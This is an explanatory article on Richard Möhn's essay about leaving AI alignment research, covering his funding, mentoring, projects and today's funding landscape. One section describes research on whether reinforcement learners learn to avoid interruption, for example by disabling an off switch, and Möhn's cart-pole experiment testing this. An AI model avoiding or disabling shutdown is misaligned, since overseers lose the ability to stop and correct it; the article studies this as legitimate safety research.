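# "I'm Leaving AI Alignment – You Better Stay": Richard Möhn's account of failing to become an independent researcher

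## The post and the four years it describes

*I'm leaving AI alignment – you better stay* (2020) is an essay by Richard Möhn, a computer science graduate living in Kagoshima in southern Japan, about trying to become an AI alignment researcher and deciding to give up after four years. AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and is part of the wider field of AI safety. Möhn posted the essay on 12 March 2020, under the username rmoehn, on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing the risks of AI.

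In most of the essay, Möhn lists what a researcher working alone needs (mainly funding, time, results, relationships and knowledge), connects these needs with arrows in a diagram, and reports how he fared on each. A dated timeline of his work follows. He writes that people had treated him well and that he was not trying to talk anyone out of the field. He adds, "I'm not saying that anyone should have done anything differently – except myself."

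Other people drew wider lessons from Möhn's essay, which itself makes no case against funders or institutions. Field-building is work that helps a research field grow; the LessWrong topic page *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* lists among its priorities bringing in newcomers, supporting those who contribute and keeping the funding systems in order. Linda Linsefors, who was interviewing aspiring AI safety researchers at the time, asked Möhn a field-builder's question: what could have been different about the world for him to succeed? She guessed that many people were in the situation he had just left, and that most of them would also quit after a few years unless someone created better support. Möhn answered her at length. A December 2021 post about improving the supply of AI safety researchers and a July 2023 overview of the field's funding both link to his essay.

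The post found a fair number of readers. A link on another of Möhn's posts, *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar*, shows it with 152 points on LessWrong. When he republished *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) on his own website, he called it his most popular article on the forum and said he thought it was useful beyond alignment. The Nonlinear Library, which turns forum posts into audio with text-to-speech software, released a spoken version. Möhn kept amending the text until May 2021 and dated each addition. The dates matter when quoting the post, because he added the passage on what he calls his biggest strategic mistake two weeks after publication and partly revised it that December.

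### A small field, seen from Kagoshima

The field he wanted to join was young. *Timeline of AI safety* dates OpenAI's founding to 2015. For 2016, it lists the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI safety one of its focus areas.

An independent researcher does research outside any employer or university, usually on grants or savings. In July 2019, Möhn wrote *Job description for an independent AI alignment researcher* to clarify for himself what he was supposed to be doing. The researcher it describes reports to nobody, or in a sense to funders, mentors and anyone who gives feedback. The duties include defining research projects, carrying them out, publishing the results and helping other researchers, along with "Make sure that the money doesn't run out." The requirements include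 an undergraduate degree or the equivalent skill in computer science, maths or machine learning, and an ability to cope with taxes, bookkeeping and financial stress.

He had run into the money problem three years before. In 2016 Möhn signed up to LessWrong to ask how he could earn a living in AI safety. Since April he had been a research student at Kagoshima University, a status that in Japan leads to no degree; he described research students as people who hang around studying or doing research and hopefully learn something. He was living on savings. The studentship would end in March 2017 and the savings some time later. He saw three ways to go on:

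- full-time research, if someone would pay for it;
- part-time research, with paid work (probably programming) for the rest of the week;
- a full-time job in something else that helped humanity effectively.

For personal reasons, whatever Möhn chose had to be remote or in Kagoshima. The openings he knew of, on the Future of Life Institute's jobs page, required him to be elsewhere and to have experience he lacked. He did not consider his position precarious, since he could fairly easily get a remote software job, though not one in AI safety.

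By then two programmes had turned him down. He had narrowly missed a place on the MIRI Summer Fellows Programme, a course run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, had rejected him for a workshop on AI safety strategy but said it might accept him for the next one. Neither answer can have seemed like a reason to stop to someone a few months into the subject.

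One commenter took his refusal to leave Kagoshima as a sign that he was less committed than he claimed. Möhn replied that he had made no claim about his commitment, but granted that he would do more good without certain preferences about family. He also said he was at the very beginning of learning machine learning. He thought that he was good at maths and computer science, so the rest would just take time, and that the hard part was finding money to live on meanwhile.

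Möhn had few colleagues in AI safety in Kagoshima. In all of Japan, he could name a philosopher at Shinshu University who had taught a course on superintelligence, a centre for applied philosophy at Kyoto University, and his own supervisor, who was gradually becoming interested. He could not talk about AI safety over lunch with the other students in his group, because he knew too little Japanese and they knew too little English.

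### From research student to funded programmer

The timeline in *I'm leaving AI alignment* begins with the year at Kagoshima University. Möhn ran an experiment on interrupting reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and reward, and spent a lot of time trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From April 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. During this time he began to program point-based value iteration, a method for planning when an agent can observe only part of its situation, because he wanted the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers, to hire him. The only entry for December 2017 to April 2018 is that he helped some people earn a lot of money for effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has.

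In May 2018 he turned to Ought, a nonprofit that studied whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into pieces small enough to hand out separately. Ought did not hire him, but he improved some of its software all the same. The program was a working approximation of HCH, an idealised arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, each of whom can consult further copies. (The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself.)

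In December 2018 he left his part-time job to write his next program of this kind, a question-answering system of his own called Jursey, with funding from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Jursey supported what he called reflection, roughly an ability to examine its own earlier workings, including a feature called "time travel". His announcement, *Factored Cognition with Reflection* (2019), is hardly longer than a link, and he wrote that he was posting it in case someone found it useful.

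By this point he had been trying to become an independent researcher for almost three years and had written code for two organisations that did not employ him. The timeline lists no alignment research project after the interruption experiment that he had chosen for its own sake.

### The project on overseer failures

That changed in June 2019. While reading the series of posts in which Christiano sets out his approach to alignment, he wrote down project ideas, which he later published as *Twenty-three AI alignment research project definitions*. The numbers run to 24, but no. 14 only points to someone else's list. He wrote each idea as one sentence, following a formula from *The Craft of Research*, a handbook on research writing. The sentence names the topic, then the question the researcher hopes to answer, then the larger matter that an answer would shed light on. No. 2 is about how an image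 classifier could recognise that a picture is unlike anything in its training data. No. 19 is about whether an adversary that searches for a system's catastrophic failures gets worse at finding them as the system gets more robust. Möhn marked no. 1 as more a study project than a research project.

To narrow the choice, Möhn posted five of the ideas on LessWrong in *Which of these five AI alignment research projects ideas are no good?* and asked readers to upvote each one they thought sound. One reader told him that votes on the forum carry different weights, so the scores didn't show how many people had supported each idea. Another pointed out that the site also displays the number of votes. He settled on no. 23, a question about iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

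IDA is Christiano's proposal for training an AI on tasks that people can neither do nor judge. Training needs a signal, such as a right answer to copy or a score for each attempt, and for such tasks people can supply neither directly. Ought's document *Machine Learning Projects for IDA* defines the method's target in just these terms. The way around the problem is to give the human overseer help from the AI itself, in rounds:

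1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person puts the answers together. This step is amplification, because the person with helpers can do more than either could separately.
2. Developers train a new model to produce the team's final answer directly, without the splitting. This is distillation.
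3. The new model replaces the old one as the helper, and the team moves on to harder questions.

The task in Möhn's experiments shows how the splitting works. It is like working out where the top card of a deck ends up after a machine shuffles the deck eight times, in exactly the same way each time. Someone who cannot follow eight shuffles can ask one helper where the card lands after four, then ask another where a card in that position lands after four more. In this way, a model that has learned to answer for four shuffles can help train one that answers for eight.

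Helpers' mistakes compound from one round to the next. Suppose each helper gets one answer in a hundred wrong, every question splits into ten parts, and a single wrong part spoils the result. The team then fails with probability $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. If the next model copies the team, mistakes included, the next round's team fails about 63% of the time. Christiano had proposed a remedy, reliability amplification, in which several copies answer the same question and the system combines their answers. With three copies, independent errors and a majority vote, a 1% error rate falls to about 0.03%, but the system has to produce three times as many answers.

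Despite the arithmetic, IDA may not need this remedy, because distillation doesn't necessarily copy mistakes. A model trained on thousands of answers, a few of them wrong at random, may learn the rule behind the right ones and ignore the rest. Each round would then remove some of the errors that the splitting had added. Möhn wanted to know when the failure rate rises and when it falls. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he planned to convert the code behind Christiano's 2018 paper on the method from supervised learning, where the model copies the overseer's answers, to reinforcement learning, where the model tries an answer and the overseer scores it. He would then deliberately make the overseer fail, measure what happened, and write a paper. At the time, he was still working through a machine-learning textbook. Christiano was paying for the project and would review it in December or January.

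The code needed a lot of work before Möhn could use it for experiments. Its original description opened with a warning not to expect it to run. The repository *rmoehn/amplification* records the changes made by Möhn and by William Saunders, who had adapted the code before him. With these changes, the code ran on an ordinary computer, without a graphics processor or a cluster. A tiny model needed about 4,000 training steps to reach nearly perfect accuracy, and could complete them in about 25 minutes. Möhn made the code save its settings and exact state with every experiment, so that he could repeat it. He also added a way to inject errors into the overseer's answers, which the project depended on.

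He published one experiment report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, "SupAmp" being his name for the supervised version. He was encouraged by one result, in which the model learned to be more reliable than the overseer that trained it. This favours the hopeful answer only weakly, because the tasks were easy and he had put in the errors himself. A real overseer's mistakes may follow a pattern, which a model could also learn. As he said in the introduction, the remaining results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his own mistakes and misunderstandings. He had sensibly chosen small, cheap runs to find such mistakes before paying for large ones. But this also meant that when work on the project stopped in February 2020, he had not published any result on reinforcement learning, the case he had set out to study. The timeline lists analyses, adapted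 code and experiments, but no paper.

### The calendar, the writing group and the camp

Möhn also did a lot of organising alongside the project. From August 2019 he maintained the *Predicted AI alignment event calendar*, a list of workshops, summer schools and deadlines. It was "predicted" because he added events before organisers announced them, guessing the month from earlier years, so that people could plan ahead. He updated it every month until April 2020. After leaving the field, he offered to continue if anyone told him they wanted it. Nobody did, so he stopped, but he published instructions for making another.

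In October 2019 Möhn started a writing group. *Looking for remote writing partners for AI alignment* invited one to three other junior researchers to a weekly video call, fifteen minutes per participant, to discuss one another's work and keep each other disciplined. He warned a prospective member that his level in maths, machine learning and research was rather low. The group reached four members and then shrank to two, one working on IDA and the other on ways to measure an AI's impact on its surroundings. When he advertised the free places, he wrote that the meetings were useful for some people and not for others, and that anyone who got too little out of them could leave.

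The last entry before he quit is the AI Safety Camp in Toronto, one of a series of programmes in which newcomers work in teams on short research projects. The organisers accepted him and chose his research proposal for one of the teams, and he began contributing in January 2020. The camp was to run from March through May, but he had failed to find a grant to cover his living costs for those months. By April the pandemic had moved the May retreat online, which would have saved him the flight to Canada but not the living costs.

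On 17 March, five days after the essay appeared, Möhn added a note to *Job description*, his website's copy of the role description he had written the previous summer. He wrote that he had quit alignment research, so the page was no longer relevant, but he would leave it up for reference until he found new work.

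## Funding and professional contacts: why each depended on the other

Möhn's funding had run out in January 2020, two months before he quit. In *I’m leaving AI alignment* he puts funding first among his requirements, "because it enables everything else", and arrows in the diagram at the top of the essay link the requirements to one another. The list below takes the links from his text and from his answers to readers:

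- With funding, a researcher can buy time and pay for travel.
- The time goes into study and research.
- Study builds the knowledge that research needs, and research produces results.
- Travel leads to relationships with other researchers, as does living near them.
- Relationships also help to produce results. When a reader asked about this arrow, Möhn mentioned joint work, feedback, encouragement, quick answers from experts and access to a university's computers, among other things.
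- Results and relationships persuade someone to provide the next round of funding.

Möhn calls a loop of requirements a "dependency cycle" when each can be met only after another. One loop runs from funding through time, study and results back to funding. Another runs from funding through travel and relationships back to funding. When Linda Linsefors asked what would have happened with more money, he replied, "More funding would unblock all dependency cycles in the diagram above." That makes sense, since both loops include funding. But he had already had funding once, for most of a year, and had not managed to use it to get another grant.

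### Nine months of funding

Paul Christiano paid Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month, which he thought would sound like a lot to a student but not to anyone who knew the market rate for software developers. This had to cover his social insurance, the days he spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without a grant. Möhn gives no total, but if the rate held throughout, he received about $45,000, or roughly $3,500 a month before tax when spread over the thirteen calendar months from January to January.

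Christiano had been making such grants for some time. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) planned to give about $120,000 that year to independent researchers, normally at $10,000 a month for one to twelve months. He wanted to support topics outside the usual research in machine learning, or people with unusual backgrounds. He expected to choose areas he already understood, since he could judge those most easily. His list of topics included amplification. An application could be as short as a paragraph, and he accepted papers, blog posts or working code as evidence of ability. By the end of 2018 Möhn had spent months improving Ought's software, so he had code to show. He may not have received the 2017 terms, because his funding began more than a year later and $5,000 is half the monthly rate Christiano had advertised.

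Christiano thought that detailed oversight and roadmaps were often unhelpful for open-ended research, so he offered to look at the work afterwards and say how much he would have been willing to pay for it. The researcher could then sell him up to half of the credit and live on the proceeds. In his example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months and produces work that he values at $300,000. She sells 30% of the credit for $90,000, which pays for her next six months. If he had valued the work at $100,000, she could have raised at most $50,000, less than her first grant, and he supposed that she might not renew. A researcher who starts slowly would have trouble funding further work under this scheme, because only finished work brings in more money.

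Möhn says his funding ended because his results "weren't obviously good enough to compel Paul to continue to fund me", though he quotes no reason from Christiano. His explanation is plausible, because his project on overseer failures had not led to a paper by the time he stopped. But Christiano also added an undated note to his document saying that he was no longer making grants, so he may have been winding the programme down anyway.

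Möhn did not spend all of his funded time on research. He considered himself good at choosing the right work and less good at doing it quickly. He spent many hours on Japanese and sports, needed about eight and a half hours of sleep, and dawdled. He noticed the dawdling at the end of 2019 and had it under control early in 2020, which he calls "too late". He also spent months studying to fill gaps in his training. Nine months was a short time to learn the basics, prepare the experiments and finish something that would convince a funder.

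### Two rejections

Möhn then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supported individuals and small projects, and to the EA Foundation Fund, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk Fund. Both turned him down. He thinks this was because he had not built good enough relationships with people who could have convinced the fund managers of his potential. As with Christiano, this is his inference, and he reports no reasons from either fund. In the note he added two weeks later, he guessed that quicker results would have persuaded Christiano or the LTFF, so even by his account, contacts were not the only reason.

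Another applicant whom the LTFF rejected made a similar guess. In the forum thread *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, this person mentioned having no references because they knew no one in the research community. But they had also put little effort into the application, told the fund they didn't really need the money, and published nothing until two months before writing the comment. Any of these could explain the rejection.

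Better evidence that contacts matter comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also gives grants to academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it can consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applicants. Any small fund must face the same difficulty, since judging a stranger's half-finished research takes hours, while asking a trusted colleague about that person takes a few minutes. In early 2020, the colleague best placed to vouch for Möhn was probably Christiano, who had just stopped paying him. If the fund managers asked Christiano, or noticed that the funding had ended, weak results may have hurt Möhn at all three funders.

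Möhn's request was a normal one for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report includes $60,000 for Adam Shimi to do independent alignment research for a year while moving from theoretical computer science. That is $5,000 a month, the same as Möhn's rate.

Möhn wrote that he knew of no other promising source of money, but at least one other funder was supporting individuals at the time. In early 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made a grant to Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer who wanted to move into AI governance, according to the funder's *Career development and transition funding* page. Abungu spent the year with two research institutes, so the grant doesn't show that the programme would have paid a programmer to work alone in Kagoshima.

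### The camp he could not afford

Möhn needed a grant to attend AI Safety Camp Toronto, where he would have had teammates and perhaps finished a project, both of which might have helped him win further grants. The organisers had picked his research proposal for one of the teams, so people in the field had looked at his ideas and found at least one worth pursuing. But he could not raise the money to live on for the three months, which would have been about $15,000 at $5,000 a month (again an illustration).

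Möhn could have continued his research without funding, though more slowly. He had lived on part-time work before, and he writes that he could do so again while he filled the gaps in his knowledge, results and relationships. "But I don't feel like it," he adds. After four years, he no longer wanted to do research in the hours left over from another job.

### The cost of distance

Möhn could have made up for the lack of colleagues in Kagoshima by travelling to summer schools and conferences, but he missed the best ones and felt he had neither the time nor the money for the next best. For family reasons, he ruled out moving to a research hub, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him remotely.

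A commenter had warned Möhn about this in 2016, in reply to his post *Earning money with/for work in AI safety*. Out of some dozens of AI researchers in the wider network, the commenter could hardly think of any who had earned serious recognition without working near other leading researchers. The commenter advised him to earn money while practising maths, or to do a PhD, and to plan on moving in two or three years. Until Möhn had written some papers, the commenter would rather give money to projects that already had grants from the Future of Life Institute. The commenter added that most of the credible researchers were funded through PhDs, postdocs or jobs in industry. Möhn described a similar problem four years later, though the commenter had seen employers and universities as the usual solution.

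One reader took Möhn's refusal to move as a sign of weak commitment, but did not mean this as a reproach. The reader wrote that everyone puts some personal wishes ahead of the rest of the world, and that Möhn should include his in his calculations. Möhn was right, in his reply, to separate how committed he was from how much good he could do. Even someone wholly committed to AI safety would have met few colleagues in Kagoshima, so the distance mattered whatever his reasons for staying.

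Another reader saw the location as a possible advantage because Möhn could interest Japanese researchers in AI safety and send the best of them west. His limited Japanese was an obstacle. He told someone in the same discussion that he could not even explain to his landlord that he needed a big piece of cloth to hang in front of his window.

### Funding for individuals in 2026

AI safety now has far more money. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the project-funding platform Manifund, Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. It usually finds grantees through its own research, which is little help to someone unknown in the field. Until September 2026, it also ran the career funding programme that had supported Abungu, which was open to applicants in any country and covered independent study. It then handed the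 programme to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety.

BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offer much of what Möhn was looking for. They pay between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000, which is enough for a year at Möhn's old rate. Applicants don't need a conventional background in AI safety, but they must show recent work, and Möhn had plenty of code. BlueDot cannot send money to some countries, including India and China, but Japan is not one of them. Recipients report on their progress every week, and BlueDot may introduce them to people who can give feedback or offer opportunities, so an applicant with few contacts may gain some along with the money.

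BlueDot Impact offers smaller Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, which can cover living costs. Its *Grants* page gives a total of $4.3 million across 1,359 grants, an average of a little over $3,000. The $15,000 for the Toronto camp would have been within the limit but well above the average. Other new programmes would not have helped with Möhn's living costs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own model-training service, but his experiments ran on an ordinary computer.

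The LTFF no longer exists. Manifund counts 100 to 200 LTFF grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025. In August 2026 the fund's managers announced that they were shutting it down. One of them wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders had set up large programmes in the same area and that the managers had other valuable work to do. Some of the grants this manager most wanted to make, including some to individuals, had also created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind the fund. The manager hoped to preserve a well-known place where individuals could apply at any time "without needing an introduction". The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals and typically gives less than $150,000. By 1 November it had not made any of its grants public.

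The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023, or 50% excluding those its managers rejected at first sight, according to its payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Recent open calls have accepted a much smaller share. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new initiative it hosts, funded 33 of 581 projects in 2026, just under 6%. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the LTFF took applications all year round and paid out about $12 million in the period reported, while grantmaking.ai had $1 million for a single round.

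Even so, people who run or advise funds increasingly describe something other than money as the main shortage. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor fund's team argues that the field has many programmes for developing people but too few organisations to employ them, and too few founders to start more. Coefficient Giving points to a lack of grantmakers in a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Dewi Erwan, who leads BlueDot Impact, called talent the bottleneck in an October 2026 interview that BlueDot published. These claims call for some caution because each organisation is trying to start, hire or train what it describes as scarce.

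The results of the grantmaking.ai round suggest that money can still be the limit, at least for small projects. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, nearly three times as many as the round could fund. *ACX Grants*, a programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten that is not restricted to AI, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that many of the other 612 ideas were great, but that sometimes there was not enough money and sometimes the organisers could not evaluate an idea deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting it.

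## Knowledge, mentoring and feedback

Möhn thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about making software, writing and working professionally, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research. *I'm leaving AI alignment* adds that the skills he lacked seem to matter more for getting results. A commenter found this unsurprising in a new field, where much of the work was still to state the problems precisely.

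Möhn's formal education had ended in 2014 with a bachelor's degree in computer science, and he saw a big gap between what he remembered of it and what someone with a master's or a doctorate knows. The months of study that Christiano funded did not close that gap. This was the third time he had studied the basics of machine learning, and when he quit he worried that he would forget them again.

Machine learning had not been the obvious choice for Möhn. In 2016 he told a commenter that he had read all the research agenda papers of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was more comfortable with their kind of mathematics than with that of machine learning. But his research group in Kagoshima was interested in machine learning. He expected them to say only "Whoa!" if he recommended provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs.

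### What he would have done differently

Between March 2020 and May 2021 Möhn changed his mind several times about where he had gone wrong:

- On 26 March 2020 he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake was probably to aim for results and a job from the beginning, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning.
- On 28 April he added that a mentor should have noticed the missing foundation and told him to study whatever AI topic he liked for a year or two, going back to easier material as often as necessary. MIRI's research guide would have been right for him, he thought, but he had strayed from it.
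- On 9 December he decided that projects might have been fine after all, if he had stayed in one area so that each built on the last. He also wondered whether that area should have been type systems (rules for catching errors in a program before it runs) and programming language theory, which already interested him.
- On 25 May 2021 he added that in a single area he would also have gone on building relationships with the researchers there.

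The December version probably fits his record best. He had already learned and forgotten machine learning twice, so he might also have forgotten what he learned in two more years of study without a project to use it in. His projects had ranged from interrupting reinforcement learners to planning methods to question-answering software, and he felt he was starting from scratch every time. A reader with a similar background who was beginning a master's degree admitted to jumping around too, and resolved to settle faster on an area where results would be useful and achievable. Möhn suggested adding that the work should be enjoyable, partly because this reduces dawdling.

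The revisions are hard to reconcile with his claim that funding comes first. He had no grant from 2016 to 2018, but he had savings and then a part-time job, and he spent much of his free time on applications and on code that he hoped would get him hired. He could have spent that time on a textbook instead. More money would have let him learn faster, and without it he couldn't do research full-time. But when he got a grant, he used part of it to learn basics that he could have learned earlier, which left less time for research that a funder could judge. At least in his case, a lack of knowledge seems to have held him back before a lack of money did.

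### Linsefors's questions

Besides her general question about what could have been different, Linsefors asked Möhn whether more funding, productivity coaching or a collaborator would have helped.

Möhn described the mentor he wished he had had at the beginning of 2016. This person would have had "patience for a bungling young person" and time for a weekly video call, and kept nudging him back to the right path. The mentor would also have structured the relationship, because Möhn would not have known which structure was good. He still didn't know how to find such a person.

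Möhn thought he would continue if he had more funding, especially with a collaborator. He tended to doubt what he was doing, but believed he could contribute something in software development, process, management and dealing with people, if not in "raw math power". He didn't think he needed much coaching, since he had mostly stopped dawdling and was unwilling to cut back on family, Japanese, sports or sleep. Still, he said it always helped to have someone look at what he was doing.

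Möhn's ideal collaborator would know mathematics and machine-learning theory in depth, like reading articles and enjoy finding new problems to solve. That is a fair description of a researcher, and Möhn's remaining work would have been closer to an engineer's or a manager's. His answer suggests that he was looking for a different job as much as for help with his research.

Linsefors also suggested that he earn money and sponsor another researcher, whose discussion partner he could also be. She argued that helping someone else succeed would do as much good as doing the work himself. Möhn liked the idea and wanted to be the kind of mentor he had lacked, but he did not want to decide whom to fund. He would have to keep up with current research, which he disliked, and he did not see how he could judge the usefulness of other people's research when he doubted that of his own.

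### Learning on an employer's time

Another commenter suggested learning machine learning without a mentor or a grant by working as a machine-learning engineer outside AI safety. The commenter agreed that it was a mistake to focus on results immediately, but did not think it was a big mistake to look for a job immediately, only to apply solely to alignment organisations. The commenter suspected that, for most people, spending a year or two as an engineer elsewhere before joining an AI safety team, instead of joining straight from university, would make very little difference to their overall impact. This might not suit people who only wanted to do theory, but Möhn had said that he enjoyed building machine-learning software.

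Möhn agreed, and could not remember why he had dismissed the possibility. He would still have needed to ask someone who had such a job what it required. After leaving alignment, he had considered spending three months on his machine-learning skills and then applying for engineering jobs, so that he could return later. This was the commenter's plan, he wrote, "only four years late". He looked for an ordinary software job instead because of the pandemic and his aversion to risking his income. He also thought his earlier attempts to get hired had hurt his research, since a single application could take him up to a week.

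This suggestion comes closest, of all those he received, to breaking the dependency cycle, because an employer pays engineers while they learn. It might not have been easy to follow from Kagoshima, since he would probably have needed a remote job in a subject he was only beginning to learn. He would also have made few contacts in alignment at an ordinary company, although he would have had better skills to show when he looked for them.

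### The interruptibility experiment

Möhn did get expert feedback on the experiment he ran as a research student in Kagoshima, and he had to give up his main finding as a result. The experiment was about whether people can safely interrupt a program that learns from rewards. An interruption deprives the program of rewards it would otherwise have collected, so the program may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) proves that one common learning method, Q-learning, is already safe in this respect, and that another, Sarsa, can easily be made so. As Möhn understood the proof's conditions, interruptions may still influence the learner as long as it ends up behaving like an ideal learner that nobody interrupts, and the learner has to visit every possible situation infinitely often.

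To see what happens in practice, Möhn trained both methods on the cart-pole task, in which a program pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole balanced on top. He used an ordinary version of the task and one that interrupted the learner whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 unit to the right of the centre. A learner that avoids interruptions should keep the cart further to the left, so he counted the time steps that the cart spent between −1 and 0 and between 0 and 1. In his first report, now headed *Outdated*, he wrote that Sarsa spent four to six times as many steps on the left with interruptions as without them, and Q-learning two to three times as many.

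Armstrong pointed out that this way of counting could make an unbiased learner look biased. Suppose two learners behave identically, each spending 100 steps on the left and 100 on the right before the cart crosses 1.0. The interrupted learner's attempt ends there, with an even count. The other learner's cart wanders beyond 1.0, where Möhn did not count, then comes back and spends another 100 steps between 0 and 1, bringing its count to 100 on the left and 200 on the right. By comparison, the interrupted learner seems to prefer the left, although neither has learned to avoid anything.

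Patrick LaVictoire suggested correcting the counts by stopping them for the rest of an attempt once the cart crosses 1.0. The counts then cover the same part of each attempt. With this change, Möhn no longer found it obvious that interruptions push the cart to the left. His figures also varied greatly between runs. The outdated report lists five runs of each method, and in three of the ten comparisons the interrupted learner spent relatively more time on the right.

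He then rewrote the report with ten times as much data. He also fixed a quirk in his program, which had always chosen the same action when two looked equally good and so made the cart's movements lopsided. Möhn, in *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, gives these average positions, where negative numbers are to the left of the centre:

| Method | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
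|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning | −0.07 | −0.16 |

The interrupted learners are still further to the left, as he had predicted. But the differences are small for a track that extends 2.4 units either way, and he did not test whether they could have arisen by chance. He drew almost no conclusions and ended the report with a list of questions, counting his own "programming and thinking errors" among the possible answers.

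Möhn could not have discovered Armstrong's objection by running the code. The program worked and the learners balanced the pole, but the count did not measure what he thought it did. When he quit, he described a similar difference between developing software, where he knew whether it worked, and research, which always left him "full of doubt" about whether it was useful. He thought more feedback would fix this, but that he would need to buy time and build relationships to get it.

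The experiment only partly supports him on that point. He got the comment for free, while living in Kagoshima, from Armstrong, who co-authored the theorem he was examining. Armstrong had a finished report with a definite claim to check. But Armstrong's comment was about whether the result was correct. A mentor on a weekly call could have asked whether the experiment was worth doing, ideally before the work started.

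### Mentors in short supply

Möhn was still thinking about these problems when Chris Leong spoke to him for *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* (2021). Möhn called money the biggest barrier, but most of his suggestions were about guidance. He said that beginners find it hard to know what to study and how, and that working through a maths textbook may not be the best way. He wanted study guides for different levels and a programme to match people who would like to work on the same project.

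Others Leong interviewed described the shortage from the mentors' side. Evan Hubinger of MIRI had taken on 14 people from an introductory course. He gave each of them half an hour a week at first, then halved the group and gave the rest an hour each. Either way, he spent seven hours a week on calls, a large part of a researcher's time for a small number of students. Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp said it was hard to get mentors to return because participants proposed the projects and the mentors often weren't very interested in them. The next camp would use mentors' proposals instead. JJ Hepburn, who advised newcomers at AI Safety Support, knew people who would not apply to the Long-Term Future Fund again after it turned them down without feedback. Leong warned that his interviewees were not a random sample and that he had been reluctant to take up the time of really senior people.

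### Fellowships in 2026

Newcomers can now apply for research fellowships that offer much of what Möhn told Linsefors he had lacked. These are fixed-term training programmes that pair newcomers with mentors, often with a stipend. MATS, a nonprofit that runs such fellowships in Berkeley and London, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, according to its *Summer 2026* page. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck and, according to a MATS guide for applicants (2026), can offer productivity coaching. The fellows share an office, meals and housing, so they have possible collaborators around them all day.

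MATS pays better than Möhn's funding did. For the twelve weeks from January 2027, it offers fellows $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows can then apply for a six- to twelve-month extension at $7,680 a month, which more than 80% of applicants get. A fellow with the full extension would have about fifteen months of funding and mentoring, compared with Möhn's nine months of funding.

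Living in Kagoshima would still put Möhn at a disadvantage. MATS strongly encourages fellows to come in person and decides on remote participation case by case, mainly based on the mentor's preference. It says many mentors are open to remote work, especially for people with family obligations, and fellows can do the extension remotely. But the winter announcement reserves remote places for "exceptional candidates".

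Few applicants get into MATS. A set of unsigned analyses, published outside MATS's own website, covers its admissions data for the summer 2026 round. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7%). Language models did the first screening and graded applications against written criteria, and 804 people reached the stage of applying to particular mentors. Another 63 whom mentors had ranked ended up on the waiting list.

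MATS does not require previous experience of machine learning, and Möhn's education would not have stood out. According to *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 35% of the summer applicants were at bachelor's level. His mix of skills would have been a bigger problem. In the empirical track, which received the most applications, research skills made up 50% of the score and soft skills 15%. The remaining 35% was for technical ability, half of it for machine-learning engineering, 20% for mathematics and 30% for software engineering, which therefore counted for only 10.5% of the total. Full marks for software engineering and soft skills would have given Möhn about a quarter of the points. The rest were for research, machine-learning engineering and mathematics, which he considered his weakest subjects.

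The score roughly predicts how well someone will do. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the same analyses, reports that application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. One coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Presumably, some applicants MATS rejects would have done as well as some it accepts.

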